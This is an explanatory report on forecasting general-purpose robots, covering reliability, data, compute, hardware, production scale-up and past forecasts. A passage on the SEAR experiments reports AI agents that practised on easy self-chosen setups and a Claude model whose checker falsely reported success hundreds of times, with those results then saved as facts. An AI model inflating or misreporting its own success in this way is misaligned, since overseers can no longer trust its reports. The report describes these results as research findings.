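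Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. In an uncut one-hour video, Figure's humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy at a quarter of a worker's speed. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. They took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and about 20 times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because robots can work long hours. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed can do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day.

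They think a bigger problem is transfer, the ability to use a skill on new objects and in new places. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Laundry and tidying offered the best evidence of transfer. One of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained in about 104 homes, could tidy homes it hadn't seen before, though it often failed on the first try.

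### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September, Figure tested whether its humanoid could do chores in homes where it hadn't been trained. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds using the Helix 2.5 model. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, reports that Figure had collected no data in these homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the chore-specific training data. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

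The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same chore data but not pretrained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. That comparison probably exaggerates how much Index adds to the usual methods, because the weaker version started from random parameters, while many robot models, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. The comparison with Helix 02 is more useful. Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in one place where Figure had trained it, and it used half as much chore data.

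Figure chose the chores and ran the test itself, but it released much more footage than usual. Brett Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed the last object on the floor, then tried again from another angle. Another robot folded four towels with almost no errors but took more than five minutes.

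Other developers have weaker evidence of transfer. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can do complex tasks it has seen before but is very likely to fail at new ones. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 came close to getting a sweet potato into an air fryer, although its training had not covered that chore.

Scores on standard tests have also risen quickly. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. However, the highest-scoring policies are the slow and expensive language models described in the previous section.

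### Paid work and demonstrations

Most people see robots only in companies' videos, which are a poor guide to what the machines can do. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene that avoids anything difficult. Independent tests are rare because they are expensive, since someone has to provide the robots and put everything back after each attempt. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies, but according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that signed up as evaluators often didn't finish their assigned comparisons.

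Long uncut runs and paid work are better evidence, although they usually involve one narrow job. Dyna Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success and at about 60% of human speed. The company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed.

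Figure's best-documented factory job was at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network. Figure has since placed 40 of its newer robots there, according to Sacra's *figure ai*, a research profile for investors.

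Physical Intelligence now rents its models to other companies, which adapt them with their own recordings. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck on a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another customer's robot smoothed the edges of parts for its own assembly after the customer spent four days improving the model. The announcement gives no success rates and mentions that some customers had network problems.

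Sales plans are weaker evidence of what robots can do. Owens reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) that Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid there, and that Elon Musk says customer shipments could begin in 2027. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid due to reach its first US customers in 2026. It will have only basic autonomy at first, and owners can book a remote human expert for harder chores.

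### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Long chores require each step to be extremely reliable. Suppose a chore has 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the chore. The chance of finishing is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The robot therefore fails nearly one time in five. Figure's dishwasher demonstration had 61 actions, so if each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would finish the whole task only 54% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, the robot could fail only about once in 6,000 actions.

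By the same arithmetic, a robot can score poorly on whole chores even if it performs individual movements fairly well. A robot that puts away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability will clear the room 56% of the time, which happens to match Helix 2.5's overall score. At 99% per toy, it would clear the room 87% of the time. Robots can therefore seem to become useful quite suddenly after small improvements in each movement.

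The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the robot can't correct them. If the robot noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, its error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and it would finish the 20-step chore 98% of the time. It could easily pick up a toy it dropped, but it couldn't repair a glass it broke. Dyna Robotics' robot, with a 99.4% success rate, folded about five napkins badly in a day, and someone could refold those. Five broken glasses a day would be unacceptable in most kitchens.

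Reliability also tends to fall when conditions change. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who set household challenges for robots, told Scientific American that a robot able to fold one sock may fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Self-driving cars had a similar problem. Waymo was testing cars on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

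### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Brooks argued in 2025 that more video will not make today's humanoids dexterous, because human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations an object makes when it starts to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches and took about four times as long.

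His second point is that speech recognition, image recognition and language models learned from forms of data that people had already refined for human use. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record a touch, store it and play it back.

Brooks also suspects that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy turns sensor readings directly into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so he thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

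Holson shared many of these doubts, and he designed his challenges partly to require better sensing. He expected the hardest ones to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 using only cameras. A camera near the fingers can show a rubber fingertip bending or a slice of bread sinking under a knife, and the network can learn to judge force from these images.

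Figure also relies heavily on recordings of people. Its *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with over 100,000 homes, to build a large training dataset. *Introducing Index* calls generalisation "a data problem" and describes an app for collecting recordings from the public. But Figure's newer robot has touch sensors and palm cameras, which suggests the company thinks a robot needs more information than head cameras provide.

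Robots without touch sensors have done delicate jobs that seemed to require them, which counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. The match experiment is also weaker evidence against such robots than it first appears, because the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, at about the speed many robots now work. But she could feel forces through the rest of her hand, so she had more information than a robot with only cameras.

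Brooks's argument that robots need touch is stronger for tasks where the hand is out of sight. One reader of his essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she could not do every manual job, and gave the example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Holson likewise says nobody yet knows how a robot without good touch sensing would find keys in a pocket. The homes test doesn't help settle whether robots need touch for such tasks, because toys, towels and beds are mostly in plain view.

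### Hands, wear and falls

Even with better sensors, robots would need durable hands. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Factories use simpler grippers instead. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells more than 1,000 kinds with two fingers, so a factory can choose one for each job. A home robot would need a single pair of hands that could handle every object in the house.

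According to Sacra, Figure's work at BMW revealed problems with wear, particularly in the forearm and wrist electronics, which the company redesigned for its next robot. Energy is another limit. Rivière and Denain found that even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but have trouble on rough ground.

Falling is a safety problem even though a small network can keep a humanoid balanced. A robot that starts to tip has to throw a leg out quickly, and the leg may hit somebody. If the robot loses power, it collapses. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

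Videos of people standing next to small humanoids can give a false impression of safety. If engineers double every dimension of a robot, its volume and therefore its mass increase eightfold. Its centre of mass is also twice as high, so a complete fall releases:

8 × 2 = 16 times as much energy

Brooks gives only the eightfold increase, which leaves out the longer drop.

Factories can put a fence around the robot. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied to Brooks that factories already accept fences around other robots, and that work is under way to extend safety standards to humanoids. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed cannot work behind a fence. Holson prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base, which is much less likely to fall if its power fails.

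A stable robot can still make a dangerous decision. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a care home resident who asks a robot to run a "nice and toasty" bath. The robot has to work out what temperature is safe for that person, and a mistake could scald them. Better models may help, so the problem is partly computational, but a developer also needs evidence that the robot behaves safely in situations nobody has tested.

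### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation can show whether a robot fails because of its body or its control system. If a skilled operator can make a robot tie a shoelace, its body is good enough, so when the same robot fails on its own, the problem must be the software. The hardware may be able to do more than the operator can make it do, because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and may struggle to control each finger. Software connected directly to the sensors and motors might do better.

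For example, Google DeepMind's developers recorded 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of a shoelace-tying task and 3,000 of a messier one. The trained robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one. People had already done the task thousands of times by operating the arms, so most of the robot's failures probably came from control rather than hardware. The comparison between the robot and its operators isn't exact, because the number of demonstrations doesn't show how often the operators failed.

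Holson's challenges suggest the same thing. An operator typically performs a task hundreds of times before the robot tries it alone. Physical Intelligence's trained robots then succeeded about 52% of the time on average. In Anthropic's beach-ball experiment, too, people using a hand controller could make a robot dog do something that Claude's program couldn't.

The evidence on speed is less clear. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. A policy that learns by copying an operator tends to copy the operator's pace, so the delay may come from the operator's controls rather than the motors. Some robot bodies can move faster. Vulcan works at close to human speed, and Dyna Robotics' napkin folder reaches 60% of that speed, but both do simple, repetitive jobs. Nobody seems to have published a broad comparison of people working by hand, teleoperated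 robots and autonomous robots on the same chores.

Few companies hire people in low-wage countries to operate robots remotely. This is a serious objection to the idea that today's robots need only better AI to take over most physical jobs, because if robot bodies were already that capable, companies could use human operators now instead of waiting for better AI.

Part of the explanation may be cost, since a robot could be too expensive with a human operator but affordable without one. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts two years, works 20 hours a day and is five times slower than a person. It costs $1.37 per hour of operation, or about $7 to do what a person does in an hour. If an operator earns $3 an hour, those five hours add $15, for a total of about $22. An equally slow robot without an operator would cost about $7, plus electricity, repairs and computing.

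Customers may also object to a stranger seeing their home through a robot's cameras. Still, the scarcity of teleoperated robots suggests that current bodies are too slow or fragile for many jobs, because a fast, sturdy robot would be worth operating remotely wherever local wages were high. The $7 estimate depends on a robot lasting 14,600 hours of use, nearly 12 times the operating hours in Figure's BMW pilot.

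## How should computational cost enter a forecast of general-purpose robots?

A forecast should treat computation as one requirement among several. A general-purpose robot needs computing power its owner can afford to run, enough computation for training, enough data, a capable and durable body, and an error rate that buyers will accept. If developers work on all of these at once, the robot arrives when the slowest is ready:

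arrival date = the latest of the dates for running compute, training compute, data, hardware and reliability

Suppose, using made-up dates, that the compute to run a robot becomes cheap enough in 2027, the compute to train it is sufficient in 2028, good bodies exist by 2031, reliability follows in 2032 and data in 2033. General-purpose robots would then arrive in 2033. They would still arrive in 2033 if motor control needed no computation at all, because the data would not be ready sooner. Lower computational needs bring the date forward only if compute is the last requirement to be met.

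The chance that all five requirements are ready by a given date is probably lower than the chance that any one of them is. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2033. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But more investment and better AI would help with all five, so the true figure would probably lie between 33% and 80%.

The rule is also too rigid, because a surplus of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Developers already use computation to make training data, and Physical Intelligence's robots did some delicate jobs with cameras instead of touch sensors.

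### Where compute trends mislead

Forecasters like compute trends because they are easy to measure. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The supply of useful robot data and the durability of robot fingers are much harder to track.

On the trend as of August 2025, robot training runs would match that year's largest AI models in compute by 2028. A forecast that general-purpose robots will therefore arrive in 2028 assumes that a robot needs that much compute, though nobody knows whether it does, and that compute is what robots lack.

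If robots mainly lack data, growth in their training compute largely reflects how fast developers have found recordings worth training on. The forecast could then be too late if a large supply of data suddenly appeared, or too early if data stayed scarce.

Raibert's early legged robot first hopped freely in 1983, on a computer about as fast as the ones AI researchers had used since 1960. Anyone forecasting from computer speed would have expected hopping robots about two decades too early, because nobody had yet worked out how to control one.

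Compute estimates are better suited to setting an earliest date, since nobody can sell a robot that costs too much to train or run.

### A worked example

Suppose that data is the slowest requirement, and that a general-purpose robot needs R times as much useful data as developers have today. If the supply grows g times a year, the wait is:

years = log(R) / log(g)

If robots need 1,000 times as much data, the wait is about 6.3 years when the supply triples each year and 3 years when it grows tenfold. Other requirements give very different answers:

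| Data needed, compared with today | Wait if supply grows 3 times a year | Wait if supply grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 times | 10.5 years | 5 years |

Counting from December 2026, the dates range from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2037. The bottom row matches Goldberg's original data gap. If Dyna Robotics' million hours of human video count in full, roughly a thousandfold gap remains. The top rows would be right if a robot could start with a chatbot's knowledge and needed recordings only to learn the physical part of a task.

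The growth rate is uncertain too. Potter notes that the datasets used for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year. But most of that text already existed, whereas people have to make robot data. Generalist AI's robot data grew from 270,000 hours to over 500,000 in five months. If that growth was exponential, the rate was more than fourfold a year. But adding a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced nearly the same increase, and at that pace the next doubling would take almost a year.

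Other companies are collecting much faster. 凤凰网's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) reports that Figure's system has to process 30 minutes of new video every second. That would be about 16 million hours a year, or nearly seven hours a week from each of the app's 44,000 weekly users. O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a million hours of human demonstrations and released a tenth of them in November. In 郑's *机器人开始"补脑"，卡在数据和算力上* (2026), an analyst relays a data company founder's estimate that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want about a million hours now and will want more than 10 million next year. The founder sells data and so isn't a neutral source, but the estimate is consistent with Figure's numbers.

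Tenfold growth therefore looks achievable for a year, but sustaining it for three would be expensive. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert who says an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, or roughly $100 in total. Figure has pledged over $1 billion for data and compute over 12 months. At that price, $1 billion spent on data alone would buy about 10 million hours. A billion hours, a thousand times Dyna's collection, would cost about $100 billion. By comparison, investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year (Lichtenberg, 2026). To reach a billion hours, developers would need either much cheaper data or robots that start earning money before the collection is finished.

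Better training methods have the same effect as faster data collection, because they reduce the amount of data a robot needs. If they halved that amount every year while the supply tripled, supply would in effect grow sixfold each year, and the thousandfold gap would close in 3.9 years instead of 6.3. Generalist AI has reported a faster improvement, but only in the small amount of data used to teach each task. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much of this data, five months later. The company had nearly doubled the much larger general dataset in the meantime.

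### How robots could arrive early

A sudden supply of data would let developers use the compute overhang. This could come from a method that made existing video usable, but is unlikely to come from ordinary collection, which adds recordings week by week. By Goldberg's count, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, around 300 times as much as Dyna's million hours. ameliakmichael suggests that the most capable general AI models might work out information missing from these videos, such as how a hand moved.

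Most of those videos don't show hands at work, and none of them record forces. Even with good data, a company might not be able to move its language-model chips straight to robot training. The co-founder of a Chinese computing company told 郑 that robot training cycles between simulation, training, real-world tests and new data. Each stage uses chips differently, so processors often sit idle. The overhang may also be shrinking. An analyst quoted in the same article says that foreign developers of robot models already use clusters of about 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, such a cluster would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, half of what the trend for the largest AI models reached in August 2025.

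Robots could also arrive early if AI systems took over robotics research. Erdil expects AI research to be automated well before plumbing, so automated researchers might be available while robots are still clumsy. These researchers could invent training methods or build more realistic simulators. ameliakmichael argues that the dates forecast from today's methods would then be too late, because the new methods might not need much more real-world data.

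Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the main objection, which is that researchers can test a better language model entirely inside a computer but have to test a better robot method on robots, which is slow and expensive. Walking is a partial exception because simulators are good enough to teach it. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran experiments on four-legged walking in a simulator, using four graphics processors at once. No simulator is equally good for hands. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

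Two experiments from 2026 tested automated research on real robot arms. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents improved a robot's skills with little human help. People first helped the agents build tools to put objects back in place and check whether each attempt had worked. The agents then ran experiments, read the results and rewrote the training code or the control program. The robot reached 99% success on tasks such as cutting a zip tie, although it could retry up to eight times.

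The physical world slowed the agents down. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and movement varied between attempts. Using eight robots instead of one made the research only about 2.5 times faster, cutting the time for this task from about five hours to two. Each robot was idle more of the time as the group grew, because the agents were busy reading one another's work. Their token use also grew faster than the number of robots.

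Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAR* that success in practice can be misleading. Language models practised five tasks on a real two-armed robot for up to 12 hours each. On most tasks, they stopped early if they succeeded ten times in a row, which happened in six practice runs. When a person set up ten new starting positions for each task, only one of the six programs from these runs succeeded every time, and two succeeded only four times. The models had been resetting the scene themselves during practice and had rarely created difficult positions. In one set of practice runs, only 10 of 64 starts required turning a T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 that the person set up.

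A mistake in judging success can ruin much of the research that follows. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether objects were in the right place. The checker reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The model saved the checker's results as facts for later sessions, and that run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

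Real-world testing also takes time because rare errors are hard to detect. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure, so a developer needs about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Programs in Wang and colleagues' tests typically took 3.8 minutes per attempt. At that rate, one robot would need eight days, and the developer would have to start again after any major change. A hundred robots could finish in two hours, so a company with enough money could speed up this testing a great deal. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. The robot in *SEAR* wore through its gripper pads during practice, and finding out whether a new hand survives a month of heavy use takes about a month.

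The remaining route is for general AI models to become good at controlling robots themselves. A reader of Inference Magazine's article argued that a truly superhuman AI wouldn't need any robotics research, because people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and such an AI should do at least as well. The argument looks stronger now that GPT-6 Astra has operated eight real robots without training on any of them. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 control a robot hand with 22 joints. Within two and a half hours, the model had produced a program that typed on a number pad at more than five keys a second.

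However, a good operator can't overcome the limits of a robot's body. Inference Magazine cites two advanced robot hands that can lift 9 and 4 kilograms, while an average man can lift at least 20 in each hand. Touch sensors and artificial muscles are still research projects, and AI can propose new materials for them much faster than laboratories can make and test the materials. Delay is another obstacle. In *SEAR*, GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement live and 41% when it had to write a program in advance, but the live attempts took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. Faster models would reduce this delay but wouldn't make a robot's hands stronger.

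### Why robots could arrive late

A skill that takes little computation to perform can take a long time to discover. The finished programs in *SEAR*, for example, run without a language model, yet some of the most capable models in the world needed hours of practice to write them. The best model's programs still averaged only 70% on the five tasks. Twelve hours of practice per task would be practical if each solution worked across many conditions, but success fell sharply as conditions changed. In simulation, Opus 5's programs succeeded 88% of the time on tasks it had practised and 60% when the scene or the robot's hardware changed. The programs it wrote for new tasks in a different simulator succeeded 29% of the time. General routines for gripping objects carried over fairly well, but solutions to particular tasks did not.

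A forecaster can't tell from the small size of today's balance networks how soon somebody will find an equally compact method for handling objects, or whether one exists. The training compute of a finished network doesn't help much either, because it leaves out the failed experiments.

The last improvements in reliability may also be slow. Under the median trend Sartor and Thompson found, a thousand times as much data would cut a robot's errors by a factor of about 4.5. That would reduce the failure rate in Figure's test in unfamiliar homes from 44% to about 10%, still far too high for a machine that handles glass. Cutting errors tenfold would take about 40,000 times as much data, so if the supply of data tripled every year, each tenfold improvement would take almost ten years.

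The best evidence against such a slow pace is GEN-1, which failed 1% of the time on selected tasks, compared with 36% for GEN-0. But GEN-1 was trained on each of those tasks separately, and the company says some jobs need even higher success rates. A general-purpose robot has to be reliable at thousands of tasks, including ones it was never trained on. Epoch AI's February review called this problem, known as transfer, the main bottleneck. Reliability could therefore improve slowly in ordinary homes even if it keeps improving quickly on selected tasks.

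### From one working robot to millions

Once one robot has the necessary skills, its developer can copy the software to every compatible machine in a day. Building the machines takes longer. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how fast production could grow, starting from these figures:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time to double at the 2022–2025 rate |
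|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They don't trust the trend for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The trend has roughly continued so far. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

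Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to set off enormous demand. They used wartime production to estimate how much faster manufacturing could grow. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year once the country mobilised. In the most comparable cases, such a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the growth of humanoid production sped up similarly for three years, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

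Accounting for factory construction and the supply of parts lowers the estimate. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so the current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any.

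Suppliers can expand because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Highly dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, because each finger joint may need its own small reducer.

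Even 10 million robots would replace only a small share of human labour, because billions of people do physical jobs. If each robot worked 140 hours a week at human speed, they would do the work of 35 million people on 40-hour weeks. At a quarter of human speed, they would do the work of about 9 million.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, describes a much faster possibility. Car factories produce about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kilograms each. If they could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. But having enough metal doesn't mean a car plant can make robot joints. At six per robot, a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times the current output of that type of reducer. Todd acknowledges that a single part could hold up production and that growth could take much longer. He also expects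 advanced AI and the first robots to help build factories, which could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past. Denain and Rivière assumed that people would run everything, so their figures could be too low if robots soon start building robots.

The first useful general-purpose robots may not be humanoids. If the new software worked on ordinary robot arms, developers could start with the arms already in factories, and new factories for making robots would matter less at first.

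### What cheap onboard control would save

Todd estimates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might add another 40 cents, and electricity about 3 cents. Running the AI could cost up to $10 an hour at first, far more than everything else combined. He expects that cost to fall threefold each year, to about a cent after six years.

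Running the balance network on the robot would save almost none of that $10. A VLA needs about 150,000 times as much computation as a balance controller, so nearly all of the cost comes from seeing, understanding and planning. The saving would be large only if the whole system could run on the robot. A $3,000 chip used continuously for three years costs 11 cents an hour, plus about a cent for electricity. The robot's total cost would then fall from nearly $11 an hour to roughly $1.

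Language models that control robots directly are much more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $12 for a three-minute attempt at a hard task, or $240 an hour. If that cost fell threefold each year, it would reach $20 an hour, a typical wage in a rich country, in about two years, and $1 an hour in five. If general-purpose robots end up being controlled this way, running costs could delay their spread by several years after they have the skills.

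Whether there would be enough chips also depends on which kind of model succeeds. Ten million robots running VLAs would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which 375,000 H100 processors could supply at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If the same robots used a model like DreamZero, which predicts video, they would need about 25 million H100s, or three years of Broadcom's shipments at that rate.

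## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they fared?

Forecasters have predicted computing power and robot running well, but have usually expected robots to become good with their hands much too soon. The evidence is limited, because few people gave dates precise enough to score, and many of those dates are still in the future.

### Moravec's four generations

In December 2000 Moravec described four generations of "universal robots". He matched each one to an animal, using his retina calculation to estimate the computing power of the animal's brain.

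| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore that somebody had programmed, without adapting to surprises |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 | Learn slowly from success and failure |
| Monkey-like | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing tasks in a simulation |
| Human-like | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

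Of the robot generations, Moravec dated only the first, which he expected "perhaps by 2010". In 2004 he also predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach the human level, 100 trillion operations a second, by about 2030.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 80 trillion FLOP/s. The card is fast only at certain kinds of calculation and needs a computer around it, but it came within roughly a factor of two of his forecast eight years early. His earlier hardware dates slipped mainly because they depended on somebody funding a huge machine. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the necessary power in about ten years by connecting a million chips, but nobody funded one.

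A robot that could do almost any simple chore did not arrive on schedule in 2010, and none exists today. By Moravec's own figures, a lack of computing power did not cause the delay. High-end personal computers ran at 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and at the yearly doubling he described, they would have passed 5,000 MIPS by about 2003.

Moravec's date depended on adoption as well as compute. He expected sales of self-steering factory vehicles to lead to robot vacuum cleaners, whose sales would then pay for machines with arms. The vacuum cleaners did arrive, and Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But a vacuum cleaner doesn't have to grasp anything, so selling millions of them taught companies little about building robot hands.

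Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, after robots had learned about the physical world, but by 2022 chatbots could hold a conversation on almost any subject. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, DeepSeek's largest model needs about 2 million MIPS to write at reading pace, less than he allotted to a monkey. A typical VLA needs about 15 million MIPS, three times what he allotted to a monkey, and robots with such models still can't do the range of chores he expected from a lizard-like robot.

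The forecast would have been too early even with the right amount of computation, because computing power set only the earliest possible date, as it did for Raibert's hopping robot. In 2018, gaming graphics cards reached roughly the speed a VLA needs, so a forecaster who had known that speed in 2000 and based a date on it would still have been at least eight years too early.

### Running, laundry and Lego

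The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about specific physical tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its first survey, of 352 researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. The third survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of choosing to try. The answers therefore concern technical possibility, not adoption.

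Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the dates from the 2016 survey. Each date is the year by which the researchers collectively gave a task a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Task | 2016 forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Mid-2021 | Not met |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 2026 | Probably not met |
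| Beat the fastest people in a 5 km race through city streets, on two legs | 2026 | Met in effect |

The running forecast was accurate. In 2025, only six of the 21 humanoids that started a half marathon in Beijing finished, but a year later a robot beat the human world record (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winning time was 50 minutes 26 seconds (Rojas, 2026, *A five-and-a-half-foot robot named "Lightning"*), an average of 11 minutes 57 seconds for every 5 km. The Ugandan runner Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes 35 seconds when he set the 5,000-metre track record in 2020. The robot's race was longer than the 5 km race in the survey, but at its average pace it would have beaten the fastest people over that distance.

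Robot sprinters improved just as quickly. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Days later the best time had fallen to 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Roboticists interviewed for Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) were unimpressed and said that sprinting is the easy part of the problem.

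Heat now seems to limit these runners more than computation does. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes a humanoid that won a 400-metre final with its hands raised near its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but in simulation the robot settled on this posture, which puts less load on the shoulder joints and keeps them cooler. In a half marathon, the engineers worry that the hip joints will overheat.

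Robots are more than five years behind the forecast for laundry. In Epoch AI's February review, they folded simple clothes fairly reliably but far more slowly than people. Folding is also an unusually forgiving task. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with a simple pinching grip, see whether it has hold of the cloth, and be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result.

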